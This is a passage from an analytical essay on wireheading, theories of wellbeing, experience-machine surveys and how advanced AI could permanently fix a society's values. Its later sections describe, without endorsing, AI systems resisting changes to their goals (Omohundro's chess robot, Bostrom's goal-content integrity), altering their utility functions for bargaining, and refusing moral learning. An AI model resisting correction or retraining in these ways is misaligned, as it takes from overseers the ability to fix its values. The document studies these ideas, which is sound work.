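If 1% or more of abstainers convert each year, abstainers never grow in number. They can still catch up with the wireheaders for a while, because the wireheaders are dying out faster, but not if the rate is above about 1.5%. These rates aren't high. A community that loses 1% of its members a year loses about a quarter of them over 30 years, and many religious or political communities might struggle to keep more of their members when the alternative is constant pleasure.

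The conversion rate probably wouldn't stay the same. The people most tempted by wireheading would leave first, so those who remained might be harder to convert, and their children might inherit or learn their resistance. But the technology would also improve, and perhaps become more tempting. The model is even less reassuring if an AI is changing people, because the AI could convert abstainers whether or not they were tempted.

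### What changes when AI does the work?

The selection argument assumes that wireheading makes a population shrink. That population might not shrink if AI systems grew the food, ran the hospitals and looked after people who neglected themselves. If the wireheaders' numbers held steady, the abstainers would need about 462 years to catch up, even with no conversions. If AI also helped wireheaders raise enough children for their numbers to grow by 1% a year, the abstainers would never catch up.

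AI would also remove some of the pressures that keep people from devoting themselves to pleasure. Someone who stops working today usually loses income, and their family or employer may step in. In an economy that didn't need human labour, stopping work would put little burden on others, so they might have less reason to intervene. Turchin's argument about collapse is weaker in such a world, because civilisation could carry on without people's work, but this also means a wireheaded society would be more likely to last.

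A wireheaded society would also depend completely on its AI systems. Turchin and his co-author imagine that an AI running the world might wirehead itself, which could cause robots and medical implants to stop working. People who had lost the skills or motivation to look after themselves would be in serious trouble.

Having the most descendants would not necessarily give abstainers control, either. If AI did most of the work and the fighting, the people who controlled it could have influence far out of proportion to their numbers. A few abstainers might run a mostly wireheaded world from the start if they controlled the AI, and a growing community of abstainers might have no power if they didn't.

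### Could people be happier without losing motivation?

Some advocates of engineered happiness want to avoid passive bliss. The philosopher David Pearce proposes raising people's baseline mood, mainly through genetic engineering, while keeping the differences between better and worse experiences. Suppose a woman's mood ranges from −2 on a bad day to +4 on a good one. Raising it by 6 points would make the range +4 to +10. She would never feel miserable, but a friend's visit would still feel better than a broken boiler, so she would have a reason to call the friend and fix the boiler. This is hardly wireheading, because her feelings would still depend on what happens to her.

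*Wireheading Done Right* proposes a more elaborate design. It distinguishes fast euphoria (from stimulants or excitement, for example), slow euphoria (from opioids or a hug), and spiritual euphoria (from meditation or psychedelics). The essay warns against pursuing only one kind. Fast euphoria reinforces whatever someone is doing, so users may repeat one activity for hours, and too much slow euphoria makes people unproductive. Drugs also bring tolerance and withdrawal.

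The essay proposes making each kind of euphoria less rewarding as it continues and the next kind easier to feel. Its two imaginary users are energetic and sociable in the morning, creative in the afternoon and deeply relaxed at night, and they never crave more of what they have just had. The design is meant to build in the limit that Turchin and his co-author say wireheading lacks.

Nobody has built anything like this, and the essay predicts that the research will take centuries. Its evidence that moods lead to one another in regular patterns comes from an analysis of hundreds of thousands of social network users, who recorded their moods by choosing from 176 words. Those patterns may help predict moods, but they don't show that engineers could safely rearrange them. A fixed daily cycle also raises a problem that Pearce's proposal avoids. If people feel wonderful every afternoon regardless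 of what has happened, their feelings become a poorer guide to what needs attention. Wireheads in the essay must understand their surroundings accurately, but they would also have to care enough to act.

If either proposal worked as intended, most of the decline argument wouldn't apply to it. People would still work, look after themselves and have children. A slightly lower birth rate would matter little for a very long time. If 99% of people adopted engineered happiness and grew by 0.9% a year while the other 1% grew by 1%, the two groups would take about 4,600 years to become equal in size, and neither would have shrunk. But people would have to leave the settings alone. Someone who could raise their mood from 8 to 10 by giving up a little motivation might do it, then do it again. Turchin and his co-author, who also favour a mild form of wireheading that is "good enough but not too good",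 think some paternalistic authority would have to control it.

*Wireheading Done Right* warns that even people who leave the settings alone could be outcompeted by "pure replicators", agents that don't care how anyone feels and put everything into surviving and multiplying. It proposes that happy people keep up by earning a living from discovering and selling new states of mind. This works only if enough customers care about such experiences, and AI might be better at discovering them. If human labour became worthless, these people would need a secure claim on the resources that kept them alive, however motivated they were.

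## Would a wireheaded future be a bad one?

Whether a wireheaded future would be bad depends largely on what makes a life go well. If only pleasure counts, a world of contented wireheads could be the best possible. If friendship, knowledge or achievement also matter in themselves, that world could lose almost everything worth having. In surveys, most people say they would not give up reality for a more pleasant illusion, but their answers depend heavily on the details of the question.

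### What each theory of wellbeing implies

In philosophy, wellbeing means how good a life is for the person living it. The three main accounts of wellbeing lead to different conclusions about the imaginary woman whose implant kept her content after she lost her job and stopped answering her friends' calls.

Hedonists think the woman's life is as good as before, because it feels as good. Desire-satisfaction theories hold that a life goes well when the person gets what they want. If she still wants her friends back, she is worse off however she feels, but if the feeling is all she wants, she is doing well. Objective-list theories hold that things such as friendship, knowledge and the appreciation of beauty are good for people whether or not they enjoy them, so she is worse off even if she misses nothing.

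In ordinary life these theories rarely conflict. William MacAskill (2025) points out in *Better Futures*, a series he wrote partly with Fin Moorhouse, that money, education and health make people better off according to all three, and that friendship usually feels good too. But a civilisation that could design minds might separate pleasure from other goods, for example by filling the future with "happiness machines" that feel bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. That future could lose almost everything of value if an objective-list theory is true. But if hedonism is true, a future of rich and striving human lives could be a tremendous waste, because the same resources could have supported far more bliss.

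### Nozick's experience machine

The best-known argument against hedonism is in *The Experience Machine*, by the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974). He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, convinced they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years they would come out briefly to choose their next experiences from a large library. Everyone could plug in, so nobody would need to stay outside to look after others.

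Nozick thought people would refuse to plug into the experience machine, for three reasons. They want to do things, not only to experience doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, but there is no answer to whether someone who has been in the machine's tank for years is brave or kind. And they want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made. He then imagined further machines that would supply what was missing by changing people's characters or producing the results they would have produced. He was most disturbed that these machines would live people's lives for them.

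In a 1989 version of the argument, Nozick compared the machine to a life of deception. A man takes pride in his art and loves his family, but his admirers snicker behind his back, his partner is unfaithful and his children detest him. He never finds out. Few people would call this a wonderful life, however happy it felt, or wish it on their children. According to Nozick, this is because the man wants to be loved by his family, not merely to believe that he is.

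Some of Nozick's objections to the experience machine are weaker against wireheading, because a wireheaded person needn't be deceived. The woman with the implant can know that her friends have stopped calling and that her contentment comes from a switch. But the experience machine at least simulates a life in which someone seems to write novels and fall in love, while wireheading may supply only constant, featureless bliss.

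Nozick separately argued that people would give up some happiness to avoid a life of "mindless pleasures or bovine contentment". He also thought most people would prefer a life that gets steadily happier to one that gets steadily less happy, even if both contained the same total happiness, which suggests that they care about more than the total.

Most of these objections don't apply to milder forms of engineered happiness. If Pearce's proposal to raise everyone's baseline mood worked as intended, people would still act, have characters and live among real friends. Nozick accepted that the machine's pleasures might be fine in limited doses, and asked only about spending a whole life on it.

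### What people choose in experiments

Nozick never tested whether people would refuse to enter his experience machine. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard published a study that reversed the question, asking students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along and could now leave. He told one group nothing about their real lives, told another that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and told a third that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that the students had not studied philosophy before.

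Dan Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave first-year students Nozick's original question and several variants. In one variant, a stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine, where he had nearly all his best experiences, and half in reality. The students had to say whether the machine or reality would be better for Boris from now on. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, repeated this question but made the two lives equally happy. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, tested whether people refuse the machine because they don't want to lose their families and friends.

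| Study | People asked | Choice | Share choosing the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Brigard | 24 students | Already inside; real life is in prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | 24 students | Already inside; real life not described | 46% |
| De Brigard | 24 students | Already inside; real life is rich and artistic | 50% |
| Weijers | 79 students | Nozick's original machine | 16% |
| Weijers | About 80 students | For Boris, with the machine far more enjoyable | 55% |
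| Rowland | 81 online participants | For Boris, with both lives equally happy | 10% |
| Weijers | 140 online participants | A permanent place for oneself | 42% |
| Weijers | 101 online participants | The same, with family and friends already in their own machines | 68% |

Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, offered people something closer to a wirehead's implant than any of these machines, a pill that produced pleasant experiences. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 53% accepted the pill, compared with 29% who accepted a machine. The pill changes how people feel but leaves them in the real world. Kelly Inglis asked about something much closer to complete wireheading, a machine that gives everyone pure pleasure with no simulated world. Only 5.3% of respondents thought this would be a good future to achieve. The two studies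 asked different questions, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but people seem far more willing to add artificial pleasure to a life than to replace the life with it.

### Does status quo bias explain the refusals?

De Brigard argued that people refuse Nozick's experience machine because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. On this view, they are attached to the life they know, whether or not it is real. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still defends this explanation and adds that people may be averse to risk. He also points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning in simulated experiences.

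The bias probably explains some of the refusals, but it can't easily explain them all. In Weijers's test of the original machine, 84% chose reality. If attachment to the status quo were the only cause, about 84% of De Brigard's students should have chosen to stay in the machine when it was the life they knew, but only 46% did when he told them nothing about their real lives. Some summaries, including the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's, report only that 13% chose reality, but that figure comes from students told that their real lives were in prison, which gave them a good reason to stay in the machine.

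De Brigard's groups were also small. When he told another group that life outside was nothing like the life they knew, 59% chose to stay. A 2011 study by Basil Smith used a more varied sample from two countries and put more emphasis on having to start again. In that study, 71% chose to stay.

Weijers's breakdown of his student results roughly shows how large the bias is. Removing distractions from Nozick's story raised the share of students choosing the machine by about 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger raised it by another 12, and splitting the stranger's past between the machine and reality raised it by 12 more. Only the last change targeted the status quo bias alone, though choosing for a stranger may also weaken it. An earlier version of the experiment found the same 12-point gap, with 75 of 124 students choosing the machine when the stranger's past was split and 45 of 93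 when it wasn't.

Even without any bias, choosing the machine doesn't make someone a hedonist. Rowland observes that people may value reality but value pleasure more. Suppose someone values contact with reality at 3 points. They would prefer a machine life with 10 points of pleasure to a real life with 5, because 10 is more than 5 + 3. But if both lives had 10 points, they would choose the real one. This would explain why a small majority chose the machine for Boris in Weijers's study and 73 of 81 people chose reality in Rowland's.

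Rowland didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist should say. He replies that he also asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) discusses a better objection. When two lives are equally happy, choosing the real one sacrifices no happiness, so even someone who is 99% sure that hedonism is true should choose it in case reality matters. Rowland's result therefore shows that people think reality might have some value, but not that they would give up much pleasure for it.

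In Weijers's 2018 study, the share choosing the machine rose from 42% to 68% when family and friends had already gone into machines of their own. Some people may therefore refuse because they want to stay with particular people, rather than because they value reality in general. But the change also made life outside lonelier, so a hedonist would expect the same result. People who had felt depressed in the past week were also more willing to plug in, though Weijers warned that he had tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests.

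Philosophers' answers aren't obviously more reliable than other people's. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality ignored or embellished the rules of the thought experiment, compared with 39% of the non-philosophers who chose it. One philosopher wrote that they could not ignore "my husband and son", although the question was only about what would be good for the person choosing.

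A perfect survey wouldn't settle the matter either, because most people could value reality and be mistaken. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation, which is that people value reality because it is valuable. Biases weaken that inference because they could also explain why people prefer reality. The experiments make hedonism less obviously wrong than Nozick's readers thought, but they provide little evidence that it is right.

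### The case for bliss

The hedonist's best argument is that a fact can't make someone's life better or worse if it never affects their experience. The deceived man in Nozick's example loses no happiness. Outsiders pity him, but hedonists can say that the outsiders are imagining how he would feel if he found out.

Hedonists can also explain why people value friendship and achievement for their own sake. These things have nearly always come with pleasure, so people had little reason to learn to value the pleasure alone. That preference may be a poor guide to a world where technology can supply pleasure by itself. The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer add that moral views distort the comparison between a real life and an identical simulated one. A real novelist, for example, gives other people something to read, so the real life does more good for the world even if it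 is no better for the novelist.

Extending this argument from one life to the whole future requires more assumptions. Someone might accept that pleasure is all that is good for a person but deny that creating more happy beings makes the world better. Those who accept both claims, and who add up pleasure regardless of who feels it, conclude that the best use of matter and energy is to arrange them to produce as much pleasure as possible. Hypothetical matter arranged this way is called hedonium. Suppose a human life needs 100 units of energy to produce 10 units of pleasure, and a simple blissful mind needs only 1 unit of energy to produce the same amount. Giving the energy to blissful minds would produce 100 times as much pleasure, so on this view keeping human lives instead would lose 99% of the future's possible value.

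A plan to convert a galaxy into matter that feels pleasure depends on a correct theory of which arrangements of matter feel it. If the converted matter felt nothing, the future would contain no pleasure, and no hedonist would want it. A device that produced strong wanting without much liking would be nearly as bad. Even a convinced hedonist therefore has reason to hesitate before acting on such a theory.

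### Can losing one value ruin the future?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, thinks a future of pure bliss could be worthless. He thinks human value has many parts, and that losing even one of certain parts could ruin everything else. People who couldn't get bored might replay a single highly optimised experience forever, and people who didn't care about reality might live in experience machines. A civilisation without consciousness might appear to flourish while nobody in it felt anything.

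The disagreement is partly about how values combine. Suppose a future scores 1 for pleasure and 0 for each of friendship, knowledge and achievement. It keeps a quarter of the possible value if the scores are added, but none if they are multiplied. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest thinking of the future's value as a product of many factors, because that captures how a single flaw could remove most of it. But multiplying isn't obviously right, since someone in great pain who gets lasting relief has surely gained something, even without new friends or knowledge.

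In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines a more general argument for Yudkowsky's view. Two sets of values can agree about ordinary choices and still disagree about extreme ones. A hedonist and a believer in objective goods both want to cure a painful illness, but they would want very different things from a machine that could rearrange a galaxy. A world fully optimized for one set of values may therefore be nearly worthless by the other.

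Carlsmith points out that this reasoning also applies to people. Some of his friends favour endless bliss, or don't mind experience machines. If slightly different values lead to worthless futures, those friends are as dangerous to Yudkowsky as an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips. Hedonists could be equally dangerous to one another if they disagreed about which pleasure was best. A person who took the argument far enough would distrust even their future self, whose values might change a little after reading a book, and would consider only their present self a safe ruler.

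Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks plenty of people would create futures far better than paperclips. He also thinks people's values might converge if they reflected for long enough, though he doesn't think anyone has shown that they would. His analysis is a good reason not to treat the fragility of value as established. It also shows how fear of a wireheaded future could become an argument for value-hardening, since anyone who believes small changes in values are catastrophic has a strong reason to prevent them.

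### MacAskill's saturation view

MacAskill offers a different reason to reject a universe of hedonium in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (April 2026), a draft that came out of his work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. The draft concerns population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist.

MacAskill starts from what he calls the monoculture problem. Suppose some resources can support 1,000 lives, and one kind of life has a wellbeing of 100 while every other kind has between 90 and 99. Most theories of population ethics rank 1,000 copies of the best life above 1,000 different lives. According to Forethought, this follows from two principles that nearly all these theories include: an outcome is better if someone is better off and nobody is worse off, and it doesn't matter who has which level of wellbeing. The problem also arises for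 theories other than hedonism, because the copied life could be full of friendship and knowledge.

On the saturation view, as MacAskill summarises it, the value of a life or experience also depends on how many similar ones already exist, and near-duplicates add less and less. Suppose the best life is worth 100 and each extra copy is worth half as much as the one before. The total value of the copies would then stay below 200, however many there were (100 + 50 + 25 + …). A thousand sufficiently different lives, each worth 90, would be worth 90,000.

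This view counts heavily against filling the universe with one blissful experience, but much less against wireheading itself. The first wireheads would add nearly their full value, and a society with thousands of very different artificial pleasures might do well. The view also gives no special weight to reality, so a varied collection of experience machines could score highly.

*The Reified Referent*, a forum post, rejects the claim that a change can improve the world if no individual gains from it. The thousandth copy enjoys life as much as the first and loses nothing from the existence of the others. The post also warns that valuing variety might encourage a wider range of feelings at the expense of tranquillity, which would worry anyone who cares most about preventing suffering. Another difficulty is that the value of creating a happy life here could depend on how many similar lives exist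 on distant planets, even if nobody here could ever know about them. MacAskill and Tarsney are still developing the view, so it is better treated as a serious proposal than as a refutation of hedonium.

### Three complaints about wireheading

People who object to wireheading may mean that a wireheaded life is a poor one to live, that the choice wasn't free, or that it harms other people. These objections need separate answers, because hedonism, even if true, would rebut only some of them.

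If hedonism is true, a life of lasting bliss isn't a bad one, however empty it looks from outside. A hedonist can object to a wireheaded life only if the pleasure is weaker than it appears, fades, or leads to suffering later. That objection would apply to Portenoy's anxious patient, but not to someone whose implant worked perfectly.

A hedonist can accept part of the complaint about freedom. Hedonism is a theory of what is good for people, so a hedonist can still think it wrong to force something good on them. Someone who was wireheaded against their will might have a better life and still have been wronged. A hedonistic utilitarian, who judges actions only by how much pleasure and suffering they produce, couldn't object to the coercion in itself, but would still have a practical reason to let people refuse and leave, because their refusals may reveal that the device doesn't feel as good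 as its designers think.

Nozick thought that a person would make no real choices after plugging into the machine. This seems to have worried survey participants less than it worried him. In Weijers's earlier experiment, students were told that people in the machine still made autonomous decisions, and 60% chose the machine for a stranger. In the later one, students were told that the decisions only felt autonomous, and 55% chose it, a difference small enough to be chance.

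The objection that wireheading harms other people still applies almost in full. A parent who neglects a child to press a switch causes suffering, which counts against the choice on any version of hedonism that gives weight to other people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even a hedonistic utilitarian should usually stay out of the experience machine, because someone outside could produce more happiness by helping two or more others plug in. If AI systems cared for the children and did the work, the objection would be much weaker.

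Future generations are harder to account for. If wireheads stop having children, people who would have been happy never exist. A hedonist who thinks creating happy people makes the world better should regard this as an enormous loss, while one who thinks only existing people matter needn't regard it as a loss. If wireheads do have children and wirehead them from birth, the children may feel wonderful, but they will have had no say in whether to be wireheaded.

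### Why a permanent decision is risky

A society that permanently adopts wireheading is betting its future on something close to hedonism being true, while one that permanently bans it is betting on hedonism being false. If either is wrong, it could lose most of the value it might have had, and because the choice is permanent, it couldn't correct the mistake.

Suppose hedonism has a 50% chance of being true, the best future scores 100, and the wrong one scores about 0. Permanently adopting wireheading and permanently banning it then each score about 50 on average. If people wait until they can identify the right theory 80% of the time, the average rises to 80. Even if waiting loses a tenth of the value, the average is still 72.

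Someone who is 90% sure that hedonism is false won't find this convincing. By their estimate, a permanent ban is worth about 90, so waiting is better only if later generations would choose correctly more than 90% of the time. The case for waiting depends on how confident anyone should be now. Past societies accepted slavery and the subjugation of women, and MacAskill and Moorhouse note that such arrangements often didn't seem obviously wrong at the time, even to the victims. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill argued that locking in today's best guesses could also lock in errors that nobody can yet see. Attitudes to simulated lives could change as virtual reality becomes more familiar, and the survey results depend heavily on wording.

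However, even a temporary ban on wireheading would cause harm, much of it to people with severe depression or chronic pain. Believing that reality has value doesn't require anyone to refuse them relief. But if everyone were allowed to try wireheading, contented users might lose interest in reconsidering, so a trial that most of a society joined could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

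## How could values become permanently fixed?

Values could become permanently fixed if whoever held power wanted to keep them, could pass them on without errors and faced nobody strong enough to interfere. An agent that plans to achieve its goals usually has a reason to protect them. Human societies have kept changing anyway, because leaders die, children disagree with their parents and rivals invade. Advanced AI might remove most of these causes of change, but it is uncertain whether an AI's values would stay the same for very long.

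### Why an agent would protect its goals

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro made an early and influential argument that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives his example of a chess robot that resists when someone tries to make it value checkers as well.

Suppose a robot that values only chess expects to play 1,000 games of chess a year. If it were changed to value checkers equally, it would play 600 games of chess and 400 of checkers, and it would be satisfied because it would value all 1,000 games. But the robot has to decide before the change, while it still values only chess, so it compares 1,000 games with 600 and resists.

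Omohundro (2009) points out in *AGI-08 Talk* that an AI that rewrites its software to work better could change its goals by accident, and everything it did afterwards would serve the wrong goals. It therefore has a reason to work out exactly what its goals are before it changes anything.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this tendency "goal-content integrity" and limits it to final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. The chess robot would still drop an opening if it found a better one. Bostrom also suggests that software may have more reason to preserve its goals than to preserve itself. If the robot could copy itself, deleting it would matter little to its goals as long as a copy with the same goals kept playing.

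### When an agent would change its goals

Some exceptions to goal preservation are rather artificial, such as an agent that values having a particular utility function, or one that deletes part of a very large utility function to save storage space. The more important exceptions involve other agents. In Omohundro's examples, an AI that has run out of money might accept payment to start caring about a marketer's products, and a defeated military AI might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction.

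Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, develop this idea using game theory. They expect most changes of this kind to meet three conditions:

- the AI expects the change to bring better results, as judged by its old utility function;
- it cares how other agents will treat it;
- other agents can observe at least part of its utility function.

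An AI could benefit from changing its own values if doing so made its promises credible. Suppose Alice can help an AI or hinder it. Her help would raise the AI's utility by 10, and the AI promises her a reward that would lower its utility by 3. Once she has helped, the AI gains nothing by giving her the reward, so Alice expects it to break its promise and hinders it, leaving the AI with 0. If the AI visibly rewrites its utility function so that breaking the promise would lower its utility by 5, Alice can trust it. She helps, the AI rewards her, and it ends up with 7 by its old utility function.

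An AI could also change its goals to bargain harder. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, an agent that visibly can't bear to receive less than $80 will probably get $80, but two such agents would both get nothing.

A series of goal changes can end in disaster even if each one looks sensible. In one of Miller and colleagues' examples, an AI built to make paperclips allies with one built to make thumbtacks, and each adopts both goals to build trust. A powerful third AI, which aims to make thumbtacks and eliminate paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its goals. The allies calculate that cooperation would produce enough extra thumbtacks to outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The first AI now works to eliminate the paperclips it was built to make. It could have prevented this by accepting a new goal only on the condition that any later change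 also be an improvement by its original goal.

These exceptions matter less for permanent lock-in than they might seem to, because the AI whose values mattered most would probably be under the least pressure to change them. Miller and colleagues expect that an AI that quickly became the most powerful agent would probably keep its goals, since it wouldn't need anyone's trust.

### Protection from wireheading can block moral learning

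Judging plans by present goals also protects an agent from wireheading. A chess robot whose goal is to win games gains nothing from a false count of its wins. Miller and colleagues add that if an AI does tamper with its win counter, people were wrong about its goal, which must have been a high count.

But the same rule can stop an agent from discovering that its goals are mistaken. Suppose an AI runs farms and is certain that animal suffering doesn't matter. It values its present methods at 10 and gentler, more expensive methods at 6. It predicts a 30% chance that studying the ethics of farming would convert it to the gentler methods. By its present values, studying is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8, which is less than 10, so it refuses to study.

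Now suppose the AI thinks there is a 30% chance that animal suffering matters, in which case its present methods are worth −40. If it doesn't study the question, those methods are worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5 on average, so it chooses the gentler ones, worth 6. If studying would reveal the truth, the AI could then use whichever methods were right. Studying is therefore again worth 8.8, which is more than 6, so this AI chooses to study.

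The second AI can learn because it accepts that it might be wrong about its values. Bostrom suggests that people often let their values drift because they too are unsure exactly what their values are. He also notes that people sometimes choose to actually change their values. Someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake.

But uncertainty about values brings back the danger that Everitt and Hutter identified. An agent that learns its values from evidence may arrange the evidence to favor an easier goal. Designers would need the agent to accept honest arguments about its values and reject manipulation, which requires some way of telling them apart. An agent that strictly preserves its goals avoids this difficulty because it rejects both.

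### AGI-enforced institutions

Goal preservation explains why one agent might keep its values. For a society's values to become fixed, something would also have to stop the ordinary turnover of leaders, generations and ideas. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill describes several ways this could happen, in response to the objection that the effects of present actions will eventually disappear. He compares history's constant change to the spin of a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable but still ends with the ball in a single slot.

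At present a constitution depends on people. Judges reinterpret it, officials ignore parts of it, and soldiers may join a coup instead of defending it. MacAskill imagines a dominant world power that wants its constitution to last forever and hands these jobs to AGI. The power would:

1. build an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal;
2. let the AGI run the country, or make every military and police robot obey the constitution and consult the AGI in disputes;
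3. store copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single accident could destroy it;
4. reload the original regularly to check that the AGIs doing the work haven't changed their goals as they learned.

MacAskill likens the last step to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Fixing values permanently doesn't strictly require a world government. One country could do it within its own borders, and two countries could sign a treaty and build all their military and police AIs to enforce it. Each would have to verify what the other's AIs were designed to do, which would take much better methods for understanding neural networks.

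The plan also requires developers to give an AI the goal they intend. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* that a dominant institution would face an easier version of this problem. AI of roughly human ability would be enough, its values would only need to be close to the founders', and the institution could use slow, expensive methods because it could ban competing systems. That is plausible, but a government that tried this too early might give permanent power to an AI with the wrong goals.

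### Immortality

Death limits how long any leader can impose the same values, because even a carefully chosen successor may reverse their policies. An uploaded mind or an AGI wouldn't age, and medicine might stop ageing in biological people. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AGI to imitate him closely, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Such a regime would have no succession crisis, and no officials with a different personality who might betray the leader.

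It is unclear how much death has mattered in practice. *AGI and Lock-in* cites Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But it also cites Anders Sandberg's analysis indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons, so immortality would do little to prolong their rule unless they could also prevent coups and invasions.

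A long life doesn't guarantee stable values. The economist Robin Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, observes that cities, firms and nations can last indefinitely and still change their values greatly. People also change over their lives. Copies of Stalin would start with the same opinions, but those in the army and those in the Politburo would have different experiences and might come to disagree. They might also compete for power, since each could want to rule.

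### Designed successors

Societies also change because parents can't fully control what their children believe. Suppose everyone holds a belief at first, but in each generation 10% of believers' children abandon it and nobody returns to it. After ten generations, about 35% of people would still hold it. If people could design their successors so that just 0.1% abandoned it each generation, 99% would still hold it.

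MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose preferences somebody has chosen, and thinks parents may eventually choose their biological children's preferences too. A dictator who could choose citizens' preferences wouldn't need to frighten anyone, because citizens would support the regime sincerely. Surveillance would also be unnecessary if the people designing those preferences could be certain that nobody would rebel.

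A free society could harden its values in the same way without a dictator. MacAskill cites Max Planck's suggestion that science advances as older scientists die and people with better ideas replace them. If moral progress works similarly, it depends on newcomers who are free to disagree. Parents who gave their children only the moral views that seemed obviously right would remove that source of progress, even though each family might think it was raising its children well.

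### Strong self-modification

People can already change their beliefs and preferences by choosing different friends, changing what they read, meditating or taking drugs. These methods are slow and unreliable, so someone who wants to stay loyal to a cause may still lose faith in it. With precise self-modification, a religious believer could make their faith immune to all contrary evidence, or a party member could make his loyalty to the party permanent, as the man in the opening example did.

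Such choices might spread well beyond extremists. MacAskill thinks communities could strongly pressure members to make themselves permanently hostile to views the community considers unacceptable, such as racism or communism. Refusing might look like a lack of commitment. Some preferences would also remove any motive to reverse them, as when a man chooses to obey a religious teacher and to go on wanting to obey him.

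Self-modification is easiest to imagine for digital minds, because engineers could edit their code directly. It would affect the long-run future mainly if the people who fixed their values also kept power for a very long time.

### Fewer disruptions from outside

A ruler with stable values can still lose power to rivals or to events. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which ended after 12 years because Germany lost a war. New technology can also spread new values, as the printing press did for Protestantism. MacAskill describes three developments that could reduce such disruption:

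- **Technological maturity.** Once a civilisation has made essentially every discovery it could make, no new invention will upset the balance of power. AI could also help leaders predict disasters and avoid mistakes.
- **Concentration of power.** A world government or a single dominant country would have no foreign rival to defeat it or to offer its citizens a better example.
- **Lasting defence-dominance.** If defending territory is much easier than attacking it, many groups could keep what they have indefinitely, even without a world government.

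Space settlement could make the third development especially important. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever claims them first might hold them permanently. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Rules for dividing space could therefore have lasting effects, even if the people writing them thought they were settling an ordinary property dispute.

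### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime could last a million years without planning that far ahead. MacAskill describes a government that is very likely to stay in power for 10 years and uses that time to secure the next 20, then uses those 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The decisive event could happen well before the technology for permanent control exists, if it gives one group enough time to develop that technology.

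Because each stage lasts twice as long as the one before, a few stages cover a very long period. If the first stage lasts 10 years, twenty stages last about 10.5 million years. A regime with a 90% chance of surviving each stage has about a 12% chance of surviving all twenty. If the risk of the regime ending is 10% in the first stage and halves at each later stage, it has about an 81% chance of lasting indefinitely. With a constant 1% risk each year, it would have almost no chance of lasting even 2,000 years.

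It is much less clear whether real governments could keep reducing their risk this quickly, since each stage might bring new kinds of threat as well as better defences. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that leaders could start small and decide later what to lock in. A group might first secure peace, then grow steadily more confident in its values over hundreds of years, so that no single moment looked like lock-in.

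MacAskill also estimates how much of this might happen this century. He expects the variance in the future's value, or how spread out the possible outcomes are, to fall by about a third. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Variance would fall by a third on average if there were a one-in-three chance of events this century settling the outcome completely, or if events were certain to shift the odds to about 79:21 in one direction or the other.

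MacAskill attributes most of the reduction to causes other than human extinction or AI disempowering humanity. His estimate is a personal judgement that depends on AGI arriving this century and causing very rapid technological growth. The mechanisms explain how the reduction could happen, but the figure of a third doesn't follow from them.

### Storing values without errors

A society that wanted to fix its values would have to preserve a record of them. Writing is a poor record because it leaves too much out. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about technologies they never imagined. An AGI could instead discuss thousands of difficult cases with an institution's founders and store what it learned about their views. If people learned to emulate human brains on computers, they could preserve the founders' minds as well.

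Digital copies can protect such a record from accidental damage. Suppose an institution keeps five copies, regularly compares them, and replaces any damaged copy with the majority version. Between checks, each copy has an independent 1% chance of damage. The majority fails only if at least three copies are damaged. The chance of exactly three being damaged is 10 × 0.01³ × 0.99², or about 0.0000098, where 10 is the number of ways to choose three copies out of five. Including the chances of four or five hardly changes this, so the majority fails about once in 100,000 checks.

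| Copies | Majority fails about once in | Chance of no failure in a million checks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 checks | 0.005% |
| 7 | 2.9 million checks | 71% |
| 9 | 82 million checks | 99% |

Each extra pair of copies makes failure nearly 30 times rarer, so reliable storage requires few extra copies. The calculation also overstates the risk, because three randomly damaged copies would rarely contain the same error, while the two intact copies would still match each other. Error-correcting codes use storage far more efficiently than whole copies do.

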